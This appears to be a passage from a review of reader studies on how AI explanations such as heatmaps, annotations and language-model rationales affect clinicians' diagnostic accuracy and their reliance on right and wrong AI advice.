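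The neurosurgeons hardly reacted to the heatmap, keeping 98% of their answers after seeing it. Of the 13 changes they made, four (31%) were wrong, compared with 18% of the changes they made after the advice. This difference is a less reliable finding, and weak evidence that heatmaps mislead, because one fewer wrong change would have lowered the 31% to 23%.

The neurosurgeons still had room to improve after the advice, since 105 of their 759 answers were wrong. The model had given the right grade for 58 of those, but the neurosurgeons switched to the model's grade after seeing the heatmap in only six.

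Their comments suggest this was because the heatmap showed where the important regions were, but not what the model had found there or why it mattered. One neurosurgeon wondered whether a coloured area marked dead tissue in the core of the tumour, then noticed that the heatmap had left out dead tissue elsewhere. A neurosurgeon who disagrees with the model about a tumour's grade already knows where the tumour is, and needs a reason to reconsider the grade.

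Many participants also often did not want explanations. Before each heatmap, Jin and colleagues asked whether the participant wanted to see one, and 23 of the 35 said yes for fewer than 30% of the scans. Participants were more likely to want one when the model had disagreed with them. Their trust in the model, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose from 5.3 to 6.7 when they saw figures for its accuracy, and was 6.6 after they had used it with heatmaps on all the scans.

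The heatmap may still have helped. Jin and colleagues had estimated from a pilot that they needed 13 participants, but that estimate was for detecting the effect of the advice, which was large, so the study could easily have missed a gain of a point or two from the heatmap. They also point out that the fixed order may have anchored the neurosurgeons to their earlier answers, so the heatmap might have had more influence if it had come first.

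### Radiologists and written rationales

A written rationale can supply the reasons that the neurosurgeons found missing. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* with 101 US radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, a series of teaching cases. Each case had a short patient description and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

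Spitzer and colleagues randomly assigned the radiologists to four arms. One had no AI. The other three received advice from GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI, prompted in three ways. The researchers left GPT-4's errors in the advice.

| Arm | Radiologists | Average length of the AI text | Cases in which the AI was right | Gain in accuracy over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | – | – | – |
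| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 24 | 63 words | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 30 | 209 words | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points (not significant) |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 189 words | 80% | 12.2 points (p = 0.001) |

The step-by-step arm also outperformed the plain-diagnosis arm by 7.2 points (p = 0.040). This comparison measures the effect of the explanation, and the result looks much better than the heatmap's. However, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 14.2 points, so the data fit a negligible gain about as well as a very large one.

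The first difficulty is that the prompts changed the answers as well as the explanations. In one case, a 59-year-old woman with melanoma of the eye had a mass behind a blind eye and many tumours in her liver. The plain output gave metastatic cancer, possibly from a melanoma. The list of five diagnoses put metastatic carcinoma first and left out melanoma. Only the step-by-step version gave melanoma of the eye as its diagnosis. A radiologist who did better on this case with the step-by-step version may have been helped by the better diagnosis rather than by the explanation.

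Over the 20 cases, the step-by-step advice was right 16 times and the plain advice 15 times. A radiologist who follows correct advice on a case they would otherwise have missed gains five points of accuracy, so this one-case difference could account for much of the 7.2 points.

Spitzer and colleagues tested in two ways whether differences in correctness explained the lead of step-by-step reasoning, and the results conflicted. When they adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step arm kept a significant lead over the arm given a plain diagnosis. They then looked only at cases in which all three kinds of output (step-by-step reasoning, a plain diagnosis and five diagnoses) were right or all three were wrong. In these cases, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. Radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with it, 89.6% with a plain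 diagnosis, 95.8% with five diagnoses and 77.6% without AI. Spitzer and colleagues object that this analysis discards the cases in which AI support mattered most. It does, but in those cases the three outputs differed in correctness, so a gain there could come from the diagnosis as easily as from the reasoning.

The step-by-step texts were also three times as long as the plain ones. After adjustment for text length, decision time and the length of the radiologists' own answers, the gain from step-by-step reasoning over no AI fell from 12.2 points to 4.6, and the gain over the plain diagnosis fell to 2.5. This adjustment may be too harsh, because a reasoned explanation has to be longer than a bare answer, so adjusting for length removes some of what the reasoning contributed. Even so, the estimated gain depends heavily on the method of analysis.

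Spitzer and colleagues believe that the step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's mistakes. Their figures support this only when the reasoning is compared with the list of five diagnoses, which radiologists followed most of the time even when its first choice was wrong. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the plain output. If the reasoning had exposed GPT-4's errors, the first figure should have been clearly lower.

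The plain output sometimes contained a brief explanation, so the experiment partly compared long explanations with short ones, which would make the effect of explaining look smaller. The two arms had only 23 and 24 radiologists, and Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that one group may have been more skilled by chance. Such a difference could have shifted the result in either direction.

The February 2024 version of GPT-4 is several model generations old, but it was more accurate on its own than any of the four groups of radiologists. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes on such cases, and its rationales would read differently, so the 12.2-point difference is a poor estimate of how much radiologists would gain from one today.

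Step-by-step reasoning probably helped these radiologists a little. A gain of two to five points over the plain diagnosis is more plausible than 7.2, and the experiment cannot rule out that the reasoning added nothing. A better test would keep the diagnosis for each case the same and vary only the accompanying text.

### Readers with less training

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) kept the advice the same with and without explanations. This experiment with 223 physicians also appeared in the review of clinicians' trust by Rosenbacke and colleagues. The participants were 106 radiologists and 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often read chest X-rays but have much less training in doing so than radiologists. Each received eight X-rays with written findings and a diagnosis. On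 a randomly chosen half of the X-rays, arrows also pointed to the area on which the diagnosis was based.

The arrows raised the internal and emergency physicians' accuracy by 5.7 points (p = 0.042). The radiologists' accuracy rose by 3.4 points, which was not significant (p = 0.120). The radiologists' smaller gain makes sense, because a radiologist who reads "pneumothorax" knows where to look, and an emergency physician may not. On the most difficult case, the arrows seemed to help the radiologists substantially too.

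The evidence that the effect differed between the two groups is weaker than it looks. The effect was significant in one group and not in the other, but this does not show a significant difference between the groups, and the two effects were only about two points apart. Radiologists were also right so often that they had little room to improve. AuntMinnie reports a similar pattern in a newer study of brain MRI, in which more experienced readers gained less from a language model's help, but that study tested the help as a whole, not the explanations alone.

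A larger problem is how Gaube and colleagues measured accuracy. All the advice was correct, and a physician counted as accurate by agreeing with it, so one who accepted everything without looking at the X-rays would have had a perfect score. The arrows made physicians more willing to agree, possibly because the arrows helped them see the abnormality for themselves or because advice with arrows looks more authoritative. Only an experiment that includes wrong advice can distinguish these two possibilities.

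The arrows also did not explain any model's output, because a senior radiologist had drawn them and written the findings. The physicians were told that both came from an AI system or from an experienced colleague. The result shows what well-placed arrows can do for physicians who are not radiologists. A heatmap from a real model would often be less precise.

### How often clinicians change their minds

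The neurosurgeons and the radiologists followed good advice fairly often. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, found that 12 reporting radiographers in the UK changed their minds far less often. Reporting radiographers have extra training and write diagnostic reports on X-rays. Each read 18 examinations of the arm, hand or shoulder, saw the AI's heatmaps, and then saw its verdict of normal or abnormal. Across 216 responses, the radiographers said twice that the AI had changed their minds and 35 times that it might have. In the other 179, they kept their original diagnosis.

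The heatmaps probably did little to encourage the radiographers. On images they considered abnormal, they disagreed completely with the heatmap's location 66 times out of 144 and agreed perfectly 32 times. Yet the AI's decision matched the radiographers' majority opinion on 26 of the 30 examinations. Radiographers trusted the AI more when they agreed with the heatmap, but those who trusted it more were no more likely to change their minds.

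Because there was so much agreement about the verdicts, the radiographers had little reason to switch. The study also cannot show whether more switching would have improved their decisions, because Rainey and colleagues had no independent diagnoses and used the radiographers' majority view as the reference standard. A radiographer who was right when the majority was wrong would have been marked wrong.

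Another study by the same group had a better reference standard but readers with less expertise. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, recruited 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers and compared their answers with the consensus of earlier reports. Both groups said they had changed their minds more often after seeing the AI's verdict than after seeing the heatmap meant to explain it. Students reported doing so after 32.7% of verdicts and 23.5% of heatmaps, and qualified radiographers after 19.3% and 14.3%.

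On examinations with an abnormality, average accuracy fell from 65.9% unaided to 57.6% after participants saw the heatmap, then rose to 72.4% after they saw the verdict. Because the heatmap came first, it explained an answer they had not yet seen, which is hard to interpret. The AI was also right on only 12 of the 21 examinations, and many participants took part on their phones. Even so, the fall in accuracy is a reason not to assume that an uninformative heatmap is harmless.

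### When an explanation adds something

The strongest evidence that explanations improve decisions comes from dermatology. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a successor to the melanoma study above, 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy of 79.9% with AI advice alone and 82.7% with explanations added (p = 0.013). With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Such explanations locate the features of a skin lesion precisely and describe them in terms that dermatologists use, so a dermatologist can check whether each feature is there.

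Ud Din and colleagues see a similar pattern across imaging studies. Explanations based on examples or clinical concepts accompanied improvements in both clinicians' opinions and their decisions in several studies, while heatmaps and similar methods more often improved only their opinions.

An explanation does not seem to help clinicians just because it is clearly worded. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, studied how clinicians and members of the public diagnosed skin conditions with several kinds of AI explanation. According to Digital Health Insights' report of the published results, clinicians' accuracy improved by 25.8% with the AI's prediction alone and by 17.7% with an explanation from a language model. The difference was not statistically significant, and the result does not support the idea that the explanation helped.

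An explanation is most likely to help more than the AI's answer alone when it gives readers new information about the case that they can check. Arrows on an X-ray show an emergency physician where to look, and naming a feature of a mole may help a dermatologist who has overlooked it. A heatmap over a tumour that a neurosurgeon has already found gives no new information. Even in favourable conditions, explanations have improved accuracy by only a few points, usually less than the advice itself did. A developer who expects an effect of that size needs an advice-only arm and enough readers to detect a difference of two or three points.

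## Experiments in which some of the AI's advice is wrong

An explanation can raise readers' average accuracy while making them worse at catching the AI's mistakes. In many reader studies the AI advice is right at least three times out of four, so readers who become more willing to agree with it will usually score higher, even if they examine the image no more carefully. The study in which physicians saw arrows on chest X-rays is an extreme case, because all the advice they received was correct. To find out whether an explanation helps readers tell good advice from bad, experimenters have to include some wrong advice and score those cases separately.

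### Measuring reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures. For both, readers have to commit to an answer before they see the advice. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out how to count them:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the reader's first answer was wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the reader's final answer was right.
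- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the reader's first answer was right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the reader's final answer was still right.

A reader who scored 100% on both measures would accept every correction from the AI and reject every error. Both measures exclude cases in which the reader's initial answer and the AI's advice are both right or both wrong, because the reader can't gain by choosing between them.

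Suppose a reader judges 100 cases. The reader's first answer and the AI's advice are both right in 60 of them. Only the reader is right in 10, only the AI is right in 20, and neither is right in 10. The table shows what might happen when the reader then sees the advice alone or with an explanation.

| | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Both right at first (60 cases) | 60 right | 60 right |
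| Only the AI right (20 cases) | 12 right | 16 right |
| Only the reader right (10 cases) | 6 right | 3 right |
| Neither right (10 cases) | 0 right | 0 right |
| Total | 78 right | 79 right |
| Relative AI reliance | 60% | 80% |
| Relative self-reliance | 60% | 30% |

With the explanation, readers diagnose one more case correctly. Under-reliance falls from eight cases to four, but over-reliance rises from four to seven. Those seven patients get a wrong diagnosis although the reader had the right one before seeing the AI's advice. An experimenter who reported only accuracy would conclude that the explanation helped slightly, but a hospital might reasonably prefer not to use it, particularly if the new errors were missed cancers and the corrected ones were false alarms.

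The gain also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose the software works less well at another hospital, so that only the AI is right in 10 cases and only the reader is right in 20. If the reader follows advice at the same rates as before, the reader still gets 78 cases right with the advice alone (60 + 6 + 12) but only 74 with the explanation (60 + 8 + 6).

The pattern in this example is realistic. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants given explanations with examples had higher relative AI reliance than those given explanations that only pointed to features, and lower relative self-reliance than those given no explanation. Both differences were statistically significant, but their confidence intervals ran from about 1% or less to 25% or more, so their sizes are very uncertain.

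*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) illustrates how a combined score can hide what happens when the advice is wrong. Written explanations raised participants' appropriate reliance, a measure that pools cases with right and wrong advice, by 2.1 points with one way of presenting the advice and 3.8 points with another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against taking the gain as a sign that participants got better at telling right advice from wrong.

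Schemmer and colleagues' measures need a lot of data. If a reader judges 50 cases and the advice is wrong in 10, relative self-reliance counts only the wrong-advice cases that the reader initially got right, perhaps seven of the 10. One changed answer then moves that reader's score by about 14 percentage points.

Most experiments on reliance have also involved people with no training in the task. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively. Twenty tested novices, and the most common settings were education, business and leisure. Explanations and other aids improved reliance in seven experiments, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. Researchers who work with clinicians usually report a simpler measure, readers' accuracy when the advice was right and when it was wrong.

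### Boxes that bring faster agreement

The most informative comparison of this kind is a 2024 experiment led by researchers at Johns Hopkins University, in which 220 US physicians each diagnosed eight chest X-rays. The group included 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, and three quarters of all the physicians were residents. They received advice from "ChestAId", which the researchers described to them as an AI tool that performed about as well as experts. For each physician, the researchers randomly picked six X-rays to come with correct advice and two with wrong advice.

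The physicians saw one of two kinds of explanation. Some saw boxes on the X-ray around the area that supposedly led to the AI's diagnosis. Others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease beside the patient's own, with text saying that the AI had found the two similar.

| Physicians' accuracy | Boxes | Prototype cases |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
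| All readings together | 75.7% | 70.7% |

In the last row, which adds up the counts for each X-ray, physicians with boxes did five points better than physicians with prototypes. The whole advantage comes from cases where the advice was right, and there it was statistically significant. When the advice was wrong, physicians got about three quarters of the diagnoses wrong with either explanation. The small difference between the explanations in those cases was not significant, but with only two such cases per physician, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The results for individual X-rays don't suggest a difference either, since physicians with boxes did better on four of the eight and physicians with prototypes on the other four.

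These figures don't show how many of the errors the wrong advice caused. For one X-ray showing a rib fracture, only 8 of 58 physicians gave the right diagnosis when ChestAId reported a lung nodule. But only 87 of 161 did when it correctly reported a fracture, so many would probably have missed the fracture without any advice. Physicians could look at each X-ray before the advice appeared but did not give a diagnosis until afterwards, so we can't calculate relative AI reliance or relative self-reliance.

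The researchers also measured what they called simple trust, or reliance without verification. The score is the degree to which a physician's final diagnosis agreed with the advice, divided by the seconds spent considering it. A high score means quick agreement, a score near zero means slow deliberation, and a strongly negative score means quick rejection. Simple trust was higher with boxes than with prototypes, whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers took this to mean that boxes could reduce under-reliance but also increase over-reliance.

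The second half of that interpretation is less certain than the first. A box takes less time to look at than a second X-ray with a paragraph of text, and physicians spent about four seconds less on the advice when it came with boxes. Because the measure divides by time, it would go up even if physicians checked the advice equally well with either explanation. A box also shows them where to check. If boxes had made physicians careless, the physicians should have made clearly more errors when the advice was wrong, but the difference was only 2.5 points.

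The physicians did not notice that the type of explanation affected them. After each case they rated how useful the advice was and how confident they were in their diagnosis, and neither rating differed significantly between boxes and prototypes. Usefulness ratings alone would not have revealed that one display led to accuracy 7.5 points higher than the other when the advice was right. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) cite a similar result from Nagendran and colleagues, who found no correlation between how useful clinicians said explanations were and how much the explanations influenced them.

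Physicians rated right advice as more useful than wrong advice. On a scale from −4 to 4, the difference was 1.23 points for radiologists but only 0.39 for the other physicians. Radiologists evidently had some sense of which advice was bad.

When the advice was right, internal and emergency physicians did better with boxes than with prototypes only if ChestAId showed high confidence, while radiologists did better with boxes only if it showed low confidence. The researchers suggest that boxes shown with high confidence especially influenced the physicians with less training, and that radiologists were especially sceptical of prototypes shown with low confidence.

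The experiment has two major limits as a test of explanations. ChestAId was not a real system, and three radiologists made its boxes and prototypes by hand to resemble those of a good system. No group received the advice without an explanation. The results therefore show that boxes work better than prototypes when the advice is right, but not whether either works better than no explanation.

### When clinicians reject good advice

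Ignoring correct advice can be a worse mistake than following wrong advice. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) ran a crossover trial in which 125 participants from 10 countries looked for bleeding on head CT scans. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the trial in 2026. Every participant read the same 50 cases in three sessions: without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with the prediction plus annotations on the scan. The second session provides the advice-only arm that the chest X-ray experiment lacked.

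*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports a study of 50 radiologists and 75 novices (other physicians and medical trainees) in which the AI's advice was correct in 80% of cases. Rejecting correct advice reduced diagnostic performance more than accepting wrong advice did. Participants tended to reject correct advice when they were uncertain, and often missed subtle bleeding as a result.

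With 50 scans and advice that is right 80% of the time, readers have 40 chances to reject right advice and 10 to accept wrong advice. Suppose a reader rejects a tenth of the right advice and accepts three tenths of the wrong advice. That reader makes four errors from under-reliance and three from over-reliance, despite being three times as likely to err when the advice is wrong. If the software were wrong half the time, the same reader would make two or three errors from under-reliance and seven or eight from over-reliance. Gaube and colleagues' conclusion therefore applies to software that is usually right, which is the kind a hospital should be buying, and doesn't mean that clinicians are good at spotting errors.

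Gaube and colleagues report that annotations reduced under-reliance and improved performance, particularly on difficult scans with bleeding. Readers can under-rely on advice only if they receive it, so the under-reliance finding must come from comparing annotated with plain advice. It is therefore evidence about the explanation itself. Yesil also reports that the odds of a right diagnosis were 1.84 times as high with correct, annotated advice as with no AI. That figure is less informative about annotations because it includes the effect of the advice and leaves out cases in which the advice was wrong.

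Participants rated annotated advice only 0.12 points more useful than plain advice, and novices accounted for much of the difference. Correct annotated advice saved less than two seconds per scan compared with no AI, and this difference was not significant.

The annotations probably did better than the heatmaps neurosurgeons saw when grading brain tumours because the annotations could reveal something the reader had missed. A radiologist can see a thin layer of blood once it is pointed out, whereas a coloured area over a tumour doesn't show the tumour's grade.

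### Heatmaps beside wrong advice

Wrong AI advice can mislead radiologists even when it comes without an explanation. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, discusses a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were wrong. Sánchez regards such findings as signals rather than established effects, because they come from single or design-limited studies. Still, the experiment raised the question of whether an explanation would have made the radiologists more cautious.

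*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 92 radiologists, about two thirds from Iran and the rest from Europe, scored 15 mammograms. They scored each breast on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, and could click to see a suggestion from what they believed was a real AI system. Eight of the 30 suggestions were wrong, six by one point on the scale and two by two points.

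Radiologists gave the right score 78% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong. Overall, they were right 64% of the time, compared with the 73% they would have achieved by accepting every suggestion. When they disagreed with the AI, they were wrong 70% of the time.

The 50-point gap probably overstates the effect of the advice. All the radiologists received wrong suggestions for the same eight breasts, and these may have been harder to score than the other 22. In the chest X-ray experiment, every X-ray came with right advice for some physicians and wrong advice for others, so harder cases could not explain the gap there. Many of the errors in the mammography experiment were also small, since experienced radiologists often differ by a point on BI-RADS.

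The experiment used three of its seven groups to test explanations. One saw only the AI's suggestions, another could also open a heatmap, and a third could open a heatmap and a bar chart of features such as the shape and density of the lesion. The number of errors did not differ significantly between these groups. The other four groups had all the explanations and differed in whether they had watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, its weaknesses, both or neither. The videos made no significant difference either.

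The radiologists opened the heatmaps in 83% of the cases in which they could, usually before they looked at the AI's suggestion. They looked at the bar chart for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 13 radiologists, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Its results still make it unlikely that heatmaps largely eliminate over-reliance on AI in reading mammograms.

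The heatmaps may not have helped because of how the researchers made them. A senior radiologist drew them over the area most likely to look abnormal, so a heatmap could mark a suspicious lump correctly even if the AI's score for it was one point too low. The score rates how suspicious the lump is, and radiologists can't check that from a coloured area.

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues made half the wrong suggestions too high and half too low. The radiologists' errors went in the same direction as the suggestion 73% of the time when it was too low and 58% of the time when it was too high. The four suggestions of each type were for different breasts, so the 15-point difference may be due to the cases. *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* calls accepting the AI's false reassurances automation complacency, and accepting its false alarms automation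 bias in a narrow sense. False reassurance is usually more dangerous, because a false alarm leads to further tests that can correct it.

Heatmaps should be most useful when a model is wrong for a consistent reason, such as relying on chest drains, because a faithful heatmap would mark the drain repeatedly. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested how clinicians respond to systematically biased AI in a randomised study of 457 clinicians, published in *JAMA*. According to *From model failure to system harm*, a paper on the safety of AI in healthcare, clinicians' diagnoses were 11.3 points less accurate with the biased AI, and explanations shown on the image did not significantly protect against its wrong advice.

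This is probably the most discouraging result for heatmaps so far. The study was much larger than the mammography experiment, and the model had a bias that heatmaps had a good chance of exposing. The study found no significant effect, which leaves room for a small benefit. But if heatmaps are supposed to make a biased model safe to use by helping clinicians catch its shortcuts, the benefit has to be large.

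### Better arguments for wrong answers

A written rationale might reveal an error better than a heatmap does, because it gives reasons that a reader can examine, but it might also hide the error better. Researchers at Seoul National University Hospital tested this with a strong and a weak language model in a study published in *Radiology* in August 2026. According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases from X-rays, CT, MRI or PET scans. RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap* adds that the cases came from a Korean teaching series and that readers chose from a list of possible diagnoses, first without help and then, in a second session, with one of the two models, chosen at random.

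The strong model, GPT-5, received the patient's details and a radiologist's written description of the images, and it was right in 76% of cases. The weak model, the older GPT-4o, received the images themselves and was right in 27%. Both wrote fluent rationales. The strong arm did not test AI that reads scans, because a radiologist had already done much of the work of interpreting the images.

Better rationales made readers more likely to accept both right and wrong advice. With a better rationale, the odds that readers rejected a right suggestion were 0.79 times as high, and the odds that they accepted a wrong one were 1.71 times as high. Two of the cases AuntMinnie describes illustrate this. A 61-year-old man with diabetes had mucormycosis, a dangerous fungal infection. Three of five readers misdiagnosed him at first, but all five were right after reading an excellent rationale for the correct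 diagnosis. A 50-year-old woman had a solitary fibrous tumour, but the model gave a rationale for synovial sarcoma, a cancer, and four of five readers accepted that diagnosis.

The rationale for the sarcoma diagnosis described a well-defined nodule that extended from the lining of the lung into the space between the ribs and lit up strongly and unevenly with contrast. A reader who checked these findings against the scan might find them all accurate and still miss the error, which lay in inferring the disease from them. Checking an explanation therefore protects readers from wrong advice only when the details they can check would look different if the advice were wrong.

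Better-written rationales do much more harm when they come from a weak model. If readers reject 30% of right suggestions and accept 30% of wrong ones when the rationales are mediocre, the two odds ratios imply that better rationales would cut rejections of right suggestions to about 25% and raise acceptance of wrong ones to about 42%. With a model that is right in 76 of 100 cases, readers would accept right advice in three or four more cases and wrong advice in three more. With a model that is right in 27 of 100, they would accept right advice in one more case and wrong advice in nine more. Some of these readers would have been wrong anyway, so the true loss would be smaller.

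The quality of the rationale may not have caused all of this, because the researchers compared rationales as the models had written them and did not write good and bad ones for the same suggestion. A model can probably write a better rationale for a wrong diagnosis that resembles the right one, and readers would be more likely to accept such a diagnosis even without a rationale. In the earlier experiment with GPT-4, radiologists followed wrong advice about equally often whether it came with step-by-step reasoning or little explanation. That comparison had its own problems, but it suggests that length and detail alone don't make a wrong diagnosis more convincing.

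### Why the results differ

The table below compares the experiments for which the share of wrong advice is known.

| Experiment | Readers | Wrong advice | Explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, 2024 | 220 physicians | 25% | Boxes or prototype cases made by radiologists | Boxes better when the advice was right, no clear difference when it was wrong |
| Head CT, Gaube and colleagues | 50 radiologists, 75 novices | 20% | Annotations on the scan | Less under-reliance |
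| Mammograms, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues | 92 radiologists in seven groups | 27% | Heatmaps and bar charts made by a radiologist | No significant difference in errors |
| Chest imaging, Seoul | 10 readers | 24% or 73% | Rationales written by language models | Better rationales increased acceptance of right and wrong advice |

All four experiments fit the idea that explanations make readers more willing to agree with the AI, though how much more depends on the display. They differ most clearly in whether under-reliance or over-reliance was the bigger problem. It was under-reliance in the head CT trial and probably over-reliance in the chest X-ray experiment, where physicians gave 322 wrong diagnoses after wrong advice and 148 after right advice, even though three quarters of the advice was right. Not all of those errors were due to reliance.

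The tasks seem to explain this better than the share of wrong advice, which was similar in the two experiments (20% in one and 25% in the other). Readers of the head CT scans had to decide whether there was bleeding, a question they could answer by looking. The physicians with the chest X-rays had to name any of a large number of conditions, and ChestAId had already filled in an answer, which they could accept, edit or discard. Accepting it took the least effort, so physicians who doubted the suggestion but had no better idea might well have left it in place.

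Differences in expertise account for some of the rest, and expertise seems to reduce over-reliance without eliminating it. In the Seoul study, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were 0.54 times as high for readers with more expertise. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found no significant difference in errors between radiologists with more and less experience of mammography, but more than half of their participants read fewer than ten mammograms a week, so few were specialists. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a study with dermatologists, cites research by Tschandl and colleagues in which wrong advice misled even experienced clinicians.

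General knowledge about AI doesn't seem to be enough to protect doctors from its errors. Sánchez's review includes a trial in which physicians with training in AI literacy were still misled by a model's mistakes. Less experienced doctors can believe even false claims that they could look up. Yamashita (2026) reports in the Japanese outlet ITmedia that, in a study by researchers at Lille University Hospital and elsewhere in France, 44% of residents trusted the name of a disease that a language model had made up.

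Experiments also differ in whether the advice came from a real model. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 7 simulated the AI. Simulation lets experimenters give one reader right advice and another reader wrong advice on the same case, which is the cleanest way to measure the effect of an error. With a real model, they can't choose which cases the model gets wrong, and these tend to be difficult cases that readers would often get wrong too.

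Simulated errors differ from real ones in ways that could push the results in either direction. If experimenters attach wrong advice to easy cases, readers are more likely to notice it than they would be in practice. But a radiologist who draws a box to support a wrong diagnosis will pick a place where the disease could plausibly be, whereas a real heatmap for the same mistake might highlight the patient's shoulder, which would be a useful warning. Experiments with simulated explanations can't test whether readers would benefit from such warnings, because the explanations don't include them. The finding that boxes did not help physicians catch errors is therefore more reliable for explanations that look sensible than for explanations in general.

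The experiments also leave out hospital conditions that affect reliance on AI. The ICE Community describes a study in which some radiologists were told that the AI's findings would stay in the patient's record permanently, and others that the findings would be deleted if they disagreed. Wrong suggestions swayed the second group significantly less. In an online experiment, nobody will ask radiologists why they overruled the software, so they may overrule it more readily than they would at work. If so, over-reliance in practice could be worse than these studies suggest.

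## Anchoring and the order in which clinicians see the AI's output

Radiologists may follow wrong AI advice whether they see it when they first open a scan or after they have written down a diagnosis. The reasons differ, and an experiment on one situation is a poor guide to the other.

In *Biasing Influence of 'Mental Shortcuts' on Diagnostic Decision-Making*, Branch, Santana and Hegdé (2022) describe anchoring as forming an initial judgement from whatever information is available and adjusting it until satisfied. In their study of mammogram reading, they found that radiologists can overlook a breast cancer when they have earlier diagnostic information about the case. Papers on medical AI use "anchoring" more loosely, for at least three effects that require different experiments to detect.

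### Three effects under one name

Seeing an AI's advice before forming a view can shift a clinician's diagnosis towards that advice. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. An AI tool highlights a lesion on a mammogram and gives it a low malignancy score. The radiologist has noticed slightly spiky edges but sets that concern aside and reports the lesion as probably benign. A biopsy later finds invasive cancer.

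Conti and colleagues separate anchoring from automation bias, which they illustrate with a radiologist who quickly signs off a mammogram as negative because the AI tool marked nothing on it. This radiologist hardly looked, whereas the one in the anchoring example examined the lesion but gave too little weight to what they saw. The distinction is sensible but hard to apply, because in a reader study both errors would appear as a wrong answer that matches wrong advice.

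A clinician can also reach the right diagnosis alone and then give it up after seeing wrong advice from the AI, because they are unsure or think the AI is the better judge. Some researchers call this anchoring too, but "revision towards wrong advice" is a clearer name, because anchoring in the ordinary sense would make the clinician stick to their first answer.

The last effect is on clinicians' ratings of explanations, not on their diagnoses. Suppose a radiologist sees the advice "pneumonia", agrees with it, and then rates a heatmap that covers the lower part of one lung. The heatmap will probably seem a good explanation, but it might have seemed just as good if the advice had been "collapsed lobe" and the radiologist had agreed with that. The rating then partly reflects what the radiologist thinks of the advice.

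Some evidence suggests that readers' opinions mix the AI's prediction with its explanation. In a mammography study summarised by the European Society of Radiology, radiologists' trust in an algorithm depended mostly on how certain its prediction was, together with a reasonable heatmap. If the researchers had asked only about the heatmaps, the answers would have partly reflected the radiologists' reaction to the prediction.

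An experimenter could directly measure how the AI's answer affects ratings of its explanation by showing the same explanation beside different answers, or by collecting the ratings before readers see the answer. The prostate MRI study by Gulum and colleagues came close to the second method by withholding the model's classification. Written rationales are harder to rate blind because the text normally names the diagnosis.

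### Weight of advice

Researchers who study how people use advice often measure its pull with a ratio called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final judgement − initial judgement) ÷ (advice − initial judgement)

Suppose a radiologist puts the chance that a lump is cancer at 20%, then changes the estimate to 30% after seeing the AI's estimate of 60%. The weight of advice is (30 − 20) ÷ (60 − 20) = 0.25, so the radiologist moved a quarter of the way towards the AI's estimate. A reader who ignores the advice scores 0 and one who adopts it completely scores 1. If the reader's initial estimate equals the AI's, the ratio is undefined and the experimenter has to leave the case out.

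The ratio measures how far readers move toward the advice, not whether their estimates improve. Going from 20% to 30% brings an estimate closer to the truth if the patient has cancer and further from it if she does not. Like the reliance measures in the experiments with wrong advice, the ratio is informative about safety only when researchers calculate it separately for right and wrong advice. A group average can also mislead, since 0.5 might mean that everyone went halfway or that half the readers adopted the advice and the other half ignored it.

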